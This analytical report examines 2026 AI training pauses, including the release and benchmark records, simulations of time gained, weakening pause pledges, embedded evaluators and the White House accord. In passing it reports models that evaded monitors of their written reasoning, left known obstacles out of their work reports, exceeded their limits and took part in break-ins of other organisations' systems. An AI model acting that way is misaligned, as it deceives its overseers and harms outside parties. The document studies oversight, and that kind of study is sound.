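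Anthropic said that it held Claude back partly to avoid starting a race. That race had largely begun once ChatGPT was out, so releasing Claude afterward was consistent with Anthropic's explanation, though also with fear of missing the market. The release was also limited at first. Only users whom Anthropic approved could use the first Claude, and the general public did not get access until Claude 2 in July 2023, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*.

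OpenAI said it halted because its own models might escape. A competitor's launch would not change that risk, so a sincere halt should have continued through one. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the halt began, and OpenAI waited nine more days before resuming. This is the clearest of the three results, but it was not a severe test, because OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and could not have produced a new model to compete with Opus 5.5 in nine days.

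The motive for the pretraining delay will be easier to judge in 2027. Anthropic's explanation will be more credible if the company starts the run in January and reports specific improvements to its security and alignment, and more credible still if the work falls short and the company extends the delay after a rival has overtaken Fable 5.2. If the run begins as soon as the new chips are ready and Anthropic says little about what it fixed, the computing shortage will be the better explanation. Knowing what conditions Anthropic had set for starting the run would also help.

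### Why motive does not settle the effect

A slowdown can have an effect whatever the reason for it. If Anthropic postponed its run only because it lacked chips, its next model would still be late, and a competitor could make the same use of the six weeks. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft may have stopped selling facial recognition to the police in 2020 mainly to protect their reputations, but police departments that wanted those companies' products still had to go elsewhere.

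Rivals' response to a pause can depend on why they think the developer paused. A competitor will probably ignore a sincere pause if it mistakes it for marketing, but may become more careful if it believes an insincere one is real.

Motive also affects how much of a delay can be attributed to safety. If a company would have waited six weeks for chips anyway, its caution added no time, even if it used the wait to improve its security. When a company has several reasons for a delay, the relevant length is the time that safety added beyond the other reasons. Anthropic has published its original and revised months, but outsiders do not know whether the November date was still achievable when the company gave it up.

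## Release records, forecasts and simulations of the time gained

Between August and early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released at least 15 models, while OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and restarted parts of their training. If a pause makes rivals speed up or slow down, the release dates might show it. The table lists these companies' main releases alongside the slowdowns. It leaves out xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, whose responses would matter just as much.

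| Date in 2026 | Released | Slowdowns |
|---|---|---|
| August | Meta's Muse Glimmer | OpenAI pauses some RL for two weeks and holds its largest planned run until the 28th; Anthropic discloses a pause in its riskier RL |
| 1 to 3 September | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | |
| 20 September to 1 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI halts training and tool use of its most capable models, and withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |
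| Mid-October | Gemini 4 Argon, Meta's Muse Wonder | |
| 26 October | | Anthropic's prospectus mentions the pretraining delay |
| Before 9 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | |
| Week of 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Meta's Muse Ember, GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | |
| By 19 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon | |
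| 30 November | | Anthropic announces its pretraining delay, its hold on some releases and the 14-day wait |

### Did Google take advantage?

Freedom Bunker's claim that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November seems to be right. Mowshowitz's *AI #190* reported in mid-October that Google had "finally" released Argon. Carbon was out by the second week of November, when Fable 5.2 overtook it on Artificial Analysis's index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed Hydrogen and Neon among the new models on 19 November.

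Google released four models in about five weeks, but it probably settled most of this schedule in the summer rather than in response to its rivals' pauses. It announced Argon on 30 September, ten days after OpenAI's halt began, which is too short a time to train a frontier model. Hydrogen is a small model, and developers often release several sizes of one generation close together. The dates do show that Google did not copy its rivals' restraint, apart from limiting access to Argon for about the first two weeks.

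### What became of GPT-6.1 Astra

The effect of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to trace, because the model's successor is now on sale. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than planned for an improved Astra model. GPT-6.2 Astra was probably also more capable than the withheld version.

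OpenAI lost ground during the delay and then recovered some of it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, which moved it past Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 to second place, behind Fable 5.2. OpenAI also cut the price by 20%. Customers who had moved to a competitor in October may not have come back, but the delay evidently did not push OpenAI out of the leading group.

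The benefit for safety is less clear. In its safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its limits. OpenAI may have corrected that fault in the extra weeks, but the new model was not plainly safer than the one already on sale.

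### Capability scores before and after the pauses

Epoch AI estimates that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by 14 or 15 points a year. At 15 points a year, six weeks of progress equals about 1.7 points (15 × 6/52), and the 11 days of OpenAI's September halt equal about half a point.

A model's published score can change by more than this even when the model stays the same. In September, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November, its score was 169. Epoch AI had just adopted a method that gives each score a range of probable values (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). But Bogaart and colleagues report that this moved the scores of stronger models by only about one point on average, so new test results probably account for some of the difference.

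A comparison therefore has to use scores from a single edition. In the November edition, the record rose from 169 for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, to 174 for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. At the usual rate, it would have risen by just under three points in those 67 days instead of five. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra then matched Fable 5.2, so OpenAI had gained about five points in 75 days, although it had halted training for 11 of them.

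The frontier rose faster across the autumn pauses than before them, and the company that had paused most kept up with it. This is weak evidence that the pauses did not slow progress. OpenAI might have gained six points without the halt, or reached the same score a week or two earlier. Anthropic's postponed pretraining cannot have affected any of these scores, because it is for a model that will appear in 2027. Bogaart and colleagues also warn that Fable 5.2's unusually large rise is "just one data point".

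The usual rate may be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as it did before. At 30 points a year, six weeks of progress would be about 3.5 points. A pause of that length would be easier to detect, but analysts would have to decide which rate to measure it against.

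A few points on an index also do not translate directly into useful or dangerous abilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### Why the dates cannot settle the question

A rival that responded to OpenAI's September halt by immediately stepping up training would have little to release as a result before 2027. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before launching it, and Anthropic had its first Mythos-class model for about four months before selling one to the public. Releases in the weeks after a pause can therefore show whether rivals brought forward or delayed a model that already existed, but almost nothing about whether they changed their research.

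There are also too few pauses for the differences to average out. If chance alone typically moves the top score 2.5 points above or below its trend, it would take about nine comparable six-week pauses to distinguish their effect from chance with reasonable confidence, or more than 100 halts as short as OpenAI's. The pauses of 2026 differed greatly from one another, and several overlapped.

Internal data are closer to the decisions but cover only the company that publishes them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's three rounds of pauses fell within those months, so they did not stop the improvement, but two figures seven months apart cannot show whether the pauses delayed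 it by a few weeks.

The September halt may show up in OpenAI's data on agent use. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay, 62% more than in September. If researchers had used no agents for the last 11 days of September, a return to normal would have raised average daily use by more than half. They could presumably still use older models during the halt, so the rebound would have been smaller, but some of October's increase may simply reflect unusually low use in September.

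In the same data, OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, and it grew faster after the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that the company put more people on it. This is a plausible benefit of slowing down, although a company could hire and transfer staff for safety work without pausing anything.

### The forecasters OpenAI asked in 2023

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tried to predict how the launch would affect its competitors. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a concern about "acceleration risk", the risk that a launch could set off a race in which safety standards fall and everyone develops AI faster. OpenAI recruited expert forecasters and asked them how different choices about timing, publicity and sales would affect measurable signs of such a race.

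The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI reported these predictions but published no estimate of the size of either effect.

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, without waiting another six months, and streamed a demonstration the same day. It wrote that concern about acceleration was one reason it had spent eight months on safety work before the launch. It also wrote that it had learned from recent launches, presumably including ChatGPT's, that quiet publicity had limited value when a new ability was easy for people to use.

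Nobody can check the forecast about timing, because OpenAI did not wait until September 2023 to launch GPT-4. The later record suggests that it could have waited and probably kept its lead. GPT-4 stayed ahead of its competitors for about a year, so a September launch would still have been first. If rivals had kept to their schedules, the public would have got a model of that strength six months later. OpenAI would have lost half a year of sales.

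OpenAI could not have known this at the time, and the delay might have done less to calm rivals than the forecasters hoped. Google had declared a "code red" three months earlier in response to ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Bing was already running on GPT-4, so by March rivals had enough reasons to hurry without another launch. The forecasters' question would have been more useful the previous autumn, before ChatGPT, when waiting could still have affected whether the race began.

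### A forecast for Chinese developers

American companies most often name China when they explain why they cannot slow down alone. ChinaTalk tries to estimate how Chinese developers would fare if American ones did slow down. It starts from a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is six or seven months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation from American models.

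If that is right, Chinese companies erase about half of the American lead by following so closely. An extra six-month hold on every American release would then deprive them of about six months of new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the gap to stay much the same. It is less optimistic about limits on computing power or research methods, which it expects to reduce the American lead, though probably not eliminate it.

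These predictions are for a slowdown by all the leading American companies, and the effect is weaker when only one slows down. The effect may also be shrinking. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the defences last, Chinese developers can already learn less from released models, so they would lose less if a company withheld one.

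### How the AI Futures simulations work

The most specific estimates of time gained come from the AI Futures Project. In its model, AI progress depends on computing power for training and for experiments, and on the work of researchers. As AI systems improve, they do more of the research, so progress speeds up. The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions, because nobody knows the right values, and compare when AI reaches certain milestones with and without a policy.

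One milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI as good at AI research as the best people, which would let a company fully automate that research. Another is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland published the first three estimates in the table on 1 December, the day after Amodei's essay. The fourth, which the project calls rough, comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

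| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks until an SAR, 4 weeks until a TED-AI |
| Wait 60 to 90 days instead | About 2 months until an SAR, 3.5 to 5 months until a TED-AI |
| Limit research on capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year until an "intelligence explosion", when AI research by AI makes progress much faster |

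Anthropic's pretraining delay is three times as long as its waiting period but, on these figures, gains only about a fifth as much time before an SAR.

### Why a pretraining delay gains so little

Lifland assumes that research continues while pretraining waits. Anthropic's staff can still run experiments, improve their methods and do more reinforcement learning on the models they have, but they lose six weeks of the new model's assistance. If, as an illustration, that model would have made their research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days would delay progress by about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the true delay.

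Customers may still get Anthropic's next model up to six weeks late. The simulation measures the later date at which AI becomes dangerous, and one late model does not change that date much if the research behind later models continues.

A waiting period differs because it applies to every new model. Researchers always work with an assistant that is at least two weeks old, and the loss grows as progress speeds up. If new models made research 10% faster every month, research with a two-week-old model would be about 5% slower than with the newest one. If they doubled its speed every month, it would be about 29% slower. This is probably why a two-week wait delays the second milestone by about four weeks.

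elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, reach a similar conclusion about timing. They are Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, and they compare waiting periods with caps on the computing power a company may use for research. A cap slows research immediately, whereas a waiting period has more of its effect later. They slightly prefer caps but would combine the two if politics allowed.

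Larsen and Dean argue that a slowdown works only if it reduces an input to AI development or makes the developer use its inputs less efficiently. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to capabilities research, so capping that share at 15% would cut the research by about three-quarters. Delaying one training run does not reduce any input if the chips move to other research. The delay would gain more time if Anthropic had left the chips idle or given them to safety teams.

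### What the estimates assume about compliance

For the 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a developer could make several small improvements without triggering the rule and use each one in its research immediately. The 14-day figures assume that the wait continues throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, but Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

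So far the 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, so a four-week delay there gives the world four more weeks only if Anthropic would otherwise have been at least four weeks ahead of its competitors.

All these numbers are medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could be much longer or shorter. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any particular detail of their proposal, which they published quickly because they thought the matter urgent.

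### How much AI really speeds up research

The waiting-period estimates depend heavily on how much AI contributes to AI research, because that determines what researchers lose by waiting for a new model.

The AI Futures forecasters think AI's contribution is already large. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, perhaps 80% of which METR attributed to AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in 2025. All the forecasters now expect an SAR in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the group, gave an SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

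Others agree with the direction of these forecasts but are less confident in them. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts are based on tidy test problems and greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He notes that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts predicted. OpenAI's pauses in the same months may explain some of the shortfall, but he is probably right that real work is harder for agents than the tests are. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

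Better measurements may not settle this soon. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

A model with different assumptions would rank the measures differently. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), progress in research methods depends on computing power for experiments, and AI does not speed up its own development. If computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A task length that had doubled every four months would then double every eight. A waiting period would gain no time in such a model, because AI assistants play no part in the research. The paper acknowledges that its central assumption is open to dispute, and METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against it. But both models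 imply that a pretraining delay gains little if the company uses its chips for other research.

### The three kinds of evidence together

| Evidence | What it suggests | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Releases and scores, August to December 2026 | The frontier kept rising and the companies that paused stayed near it | What would have happened without the pauses |
| Forecasts about GPT-4, 2023 | A further six-month wait and a quieter launch would have slowed the race | How much, or whether the forecasters were right |
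| AI Futures simulations, 2026 | Limits on using new models for research gain far more time than a late pretraining run | How much AI really speeds up research |

The release record and the simulations both indicate that one pause of a few weeks makes little difference to the pace of the field. The simulated delay of two or three days is too short to see in the release record, so the record cannot confirm that estimate, but it is evidence against any claim that the 2026 pauses held the frontier back by months.

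The 2023 forecasters expected a larger effect, but from a much longer delay, and they were asking whether a launch makes competitors hurry. Withholding a release can keep competitors from hurrying even while the developer's own research continues at full speed, so a delay that gains almost nothing in the simulations might still have mattered in 2022 or 2023. There is little sign of such an effect in the autumn of 2026, perhaps because every large developer was already racing.

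A developer's lead also limits what it can achieve by slowing down alone. A 14-day wait might gain two to four weeks, which is less than the seven weeks for which a model typically leads Epoch AI's index. A 15% cap on research would gain far more time if every developer adopted it, but a company that adopted it alone would be delayed by about a year, and a rival that had been seven weeks behind would end up more than ten months ahead.

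## Whether promises and practices of restraint spread to other companies

A developer that slows down alone can lose its lead, so it has a strong interest in making its rivals more careful too. In his November essay, Amodei describes three ways his "race to the top" can do this. A company can publish safety methods that others then use. It can follow responsible practices that attract good staff, which gives other companies a reason to adopt them too. It can also publish detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the whole industry.

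He gives the most detail about staff. He writes that once a few recruits have told the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, X, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody organises it. The claim is plausible, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But he gives no example of X in that passage, so outsiders cannot check the claim against a particular case.

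Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low, so he thinks drawing rivals into a race towards safer practice does not justify drawing them into a race to superintelligence. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can influence others from second place, which weakens the argument for being first. And he worries that job candidates may praise one of Anthropic's practices mainly to show that they would fit in there, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

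The objection is hard to dismiss because a rival that loses researchers and customers to Anthropic has reason both to copy its safety practices and to build a better model quickly. Nothing in Amodei's theory shows that the effect on safety is larger, so it helps to look at what other companies copied.

### Promises to pause

Pause clauses, the passages in safety policies that set out when a company will stop training or release, provide the longest record of whether such promises spread. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required stronger protections at each level. Anthropic said it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Other leading companies later published their own policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic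 is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

| Date | Policy | What it said about stopping |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Pause training if safety measures fall behind |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Stop developing a model if its risk stays above "high" after safeguards |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Put work on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards are not ready |
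| May 2024 | Seoul commitments, signed by 16 companies | Do not build or deploy a model if its risks stay above the company's own limits |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind's revised framework | Adoption may depend on what other companies do |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised framework | Requirements may change if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Version 3 of Anthropic's policy | Pause only with a significant lead over competitors |

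OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. All three documents have the same structure, with tests for dangerous abilities, thresholds, and safeguards that become compulsory once a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were probably partly imitating Anthropic, but governments were also asking for such policies. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies, including how they would decide whether to keep scaling up. The evaluators now at METR were also promoting the idea to several companies. Anthropic showed that a company could publish such a policy, but its rivals might well have written theirs within a year without its example.

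The promise spread furthest through the Seoul commitments. At a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks within limits. But each company set its own limits, and nobody could enforce them. Zhipu still let anyone download GLM-5.3 two years later.

### How the promises became conditional

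The promises began to weaken within a year of Seoul. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether organizations "across the field adopt similar protocols". Two months later OpenAI wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar exception by then.

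A reasonable argument for these clauses is that a company protects few people by refusing to offer a dangerous ability that is already freely available. But if every company may relax when one rival does, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everybody. The clauses also make any pause a weaker signal, because rivals know in advance that competition may end it.

Anthropic had meanwhile changed another of its early promises. In 2023 it committed to define the requirements for ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because tests suggested the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete found that the policy still did not define ASL-4 in the way Anthropic had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that it had set capability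 thresholds for ASL-4, but it had not published the detailed warning tests it had originally promised with them. It had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF linked from its list of past versions, where few people were likely to look.

The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3 of the policy dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Anthropic would now delay development only if it had a significant lead and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The new version separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

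Critics replied that the promise was meant to hold under competition. Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and a promise that lapses when it becomes hard to keep gives people little reason to trust the next one. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, was more sympathetic but warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. The new condition has some logic, since a developer with no lead gains the world no time by stopping. But Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant, and a company that does not want to stop can easily conclude that it isn't.

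Written promises have been a poor guide to what companies do. They weakened their policies between 2024 and early 2026, yet most of the known training pauses came in the second half of 2026. OpenAI applied its own written rule when it slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic postponed pretraining nine months after dropping its broader pledge. The summer's break-ins seem to have mattered more than the wording of either policy.

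### Evaluators inside the companies

The use of outside evaluators is a better test of whether practices spread, because the dates and terms are public. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give a resident team of outsiders continuing access similar to an employee's. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step and asked governments to require its competitors to do the same.

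Evaluators come first in the plan because the other steps depend on them. A company that agrees to slow down needs to know whether its rivals have done so, and evaluators working inside a company can see training as it happens. Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators access. He wrote that pacing "has been a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. No other rival responded so quickly to a company's restraint. But Altman promised only access, which requires a company to give up some privacy and staff time and need not delay anything.

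On 18 September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture itself, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator with a large contract has a reason to keep its client happy, even if it is formally independent.

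METR's team at Anthropic has stronger terms. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders must examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

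OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR and three others that study model behaviour (Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce). They can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But each assessor receives only what its project needs.

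Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to control them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

| Company | Evaluators | Size and length | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | One person each, three weeks in the summer | Monitoring of internal agents | Broad summary; they could not disclose redactions independently |
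| Anthropic | METR | Six people, ongoing | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Early stage | The section of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Attempts by models to escape control | Public reports; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
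| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks | OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings for OpenAI and the public |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI linked the project to the White House accord, a weaker commitment, and did not mention the September pledge. He makes a similar complaint about both companies in his reaction to Amodei's second essay, writing that they are letting evaluators in but that protecting their intellectual property has turned out to be expensive and awkward.

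The small number of researchers is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks Amodei's comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of practice. Six people can hardly read all the company's records and also run their own tests. They could probably still tell whether a large training run had stopped, which outsiders could not determine for the 2026 pauses. METR's work at OpenAI could also answer that question, because it will concentrate on the company's largest RL run.

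### Did OpenAI copy Anthropic?

Altman's pledge followed Amodei's so closely that it was clearly a response, but the practice is older than either pledge. METR and Redwood Research began their pilot inside OpenAI on 21 July, more than seven weeks before Amodei's essay, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI had discovered its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in only the day before, so the three organisations had presumably arranged the pilot before that discovery.

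Anthropic had already given METR unredacted internal documents and interviews with key employees for a review of its 2025 risk report, according to METR. Some years earlier, METR had tested models for both companies informally. Long before Amodei proposed such access, METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had no formal arrangements or promises of access and wanted them.

Anthropic's example may have had more influence on the terms evaluators were given. In the summer METR and Redwood agreed to let OpenAI redact their findings, and they could not independently tell the public what it had removed. Anthropic then let METR dispute redactions publicly, and by November OpenAI had accepted that Apollo could explain the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator that works with both companies can ask one for the terms it got from the other. This is close to what Amodei calls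 a race to the top, though nobody has published the negotiations. Anthropic also needed some pressure. Reuters reported that both companies had at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

Both companies had other reasons to allow outside assessments. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI announced its four assessors shortly after California sued it over what the state called a loss of control. Transluce had published its agreement three days before OpenAI's announcement, so the plans were probably well advanced when California sued.

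In July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay, employees of AI companies published the open letter on pacing that some of Anthropic's senior leaders signed. Amodei linked to it when he used the phrase "pacing the frontier". Pressure from employees may explain much of what the executives did in the autumn. If staff at several companies wanted the same thing, their employers may have been responding to them rather than to each other. But the letter also fits Amodei's theory that employees carry expectations from one company to the next. A company with an unpopular safety record could lose employees to one with a better record, even if its chief executive had never read a competitor's policy.

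### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The signatories agreed to four layers of control, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

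1. Monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them.
4. Make an independent committee of the board responsible for seeing that the company fixes any problems.

Within 17 days, a practice that one company had offered alone became a vaguer promise by the main American developers. Amodei wanted a resident team with an employee's access, but a signatory of the accord can hire an auditor for a short review. The accord provides no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release models.

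Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the accord a light approach and notes that Trump described it as "self-policing". In June he had ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before release, so the firm sees the accord as a move away from government review. The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. They also agreed to meet to set common standards, and companies that want more than the minimum can argue for it at those meetings.

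### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers showed less interest in slowing down than in being audited. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, as he had supported the idea of a joint pause in January. Google then released four models in the autumn. Freedom Bunker reported that Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, had said in September that the company was seeing "all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google's position is consistent if Hassabis wants a pause only when everybody takes part, but it does little to help a company that has paused alone.

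Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, posted "Dario is right". He added that research itself was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His proposal is much narrower than Amodei's because it leaves research untouched. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concludes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the full plan.

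Mark Zuckerberg was the most openly sceptical about a general slowdown, but he welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step" that should make people more confident in the technology. The accord had an advantage for Meta because companies promised safer models without having to build them more slowly.

These reactions suggest a limit to the race to the top. Rivals quickly accepted outside audits, which AI companies present as a way to make development safer without slowing it down. In the first days after Anthropic's November announcement, no large rival announced a postponed training run or a waiting period to match Anthropic's, though it was too early to expect one. In the theory of races, a practice is easier to copy when the first company to adopt it loses little by being alone, and a company loses much less by accepting audits alone than by pausing alone.

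### How voluntary practice became law

A law can make a voluntary practice mandatory for rivals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. Companies first created these frameworks voluntarily, starting with Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

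This may be the most lasting effect of one company's restraint on others, because competitors can no longer choose not to publish a framework. But the law does not specify when a company must pause. If a developer puts a promise to pause in its framework, California can penalise it for breaking that promise, so its lawyers have a reason to leave the promise out. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's separate compliance framework for SB 53 as a sign that companies will send the government one document and work from another. He doubts that any reporting rule could be written to stop a determined company from gaming it.

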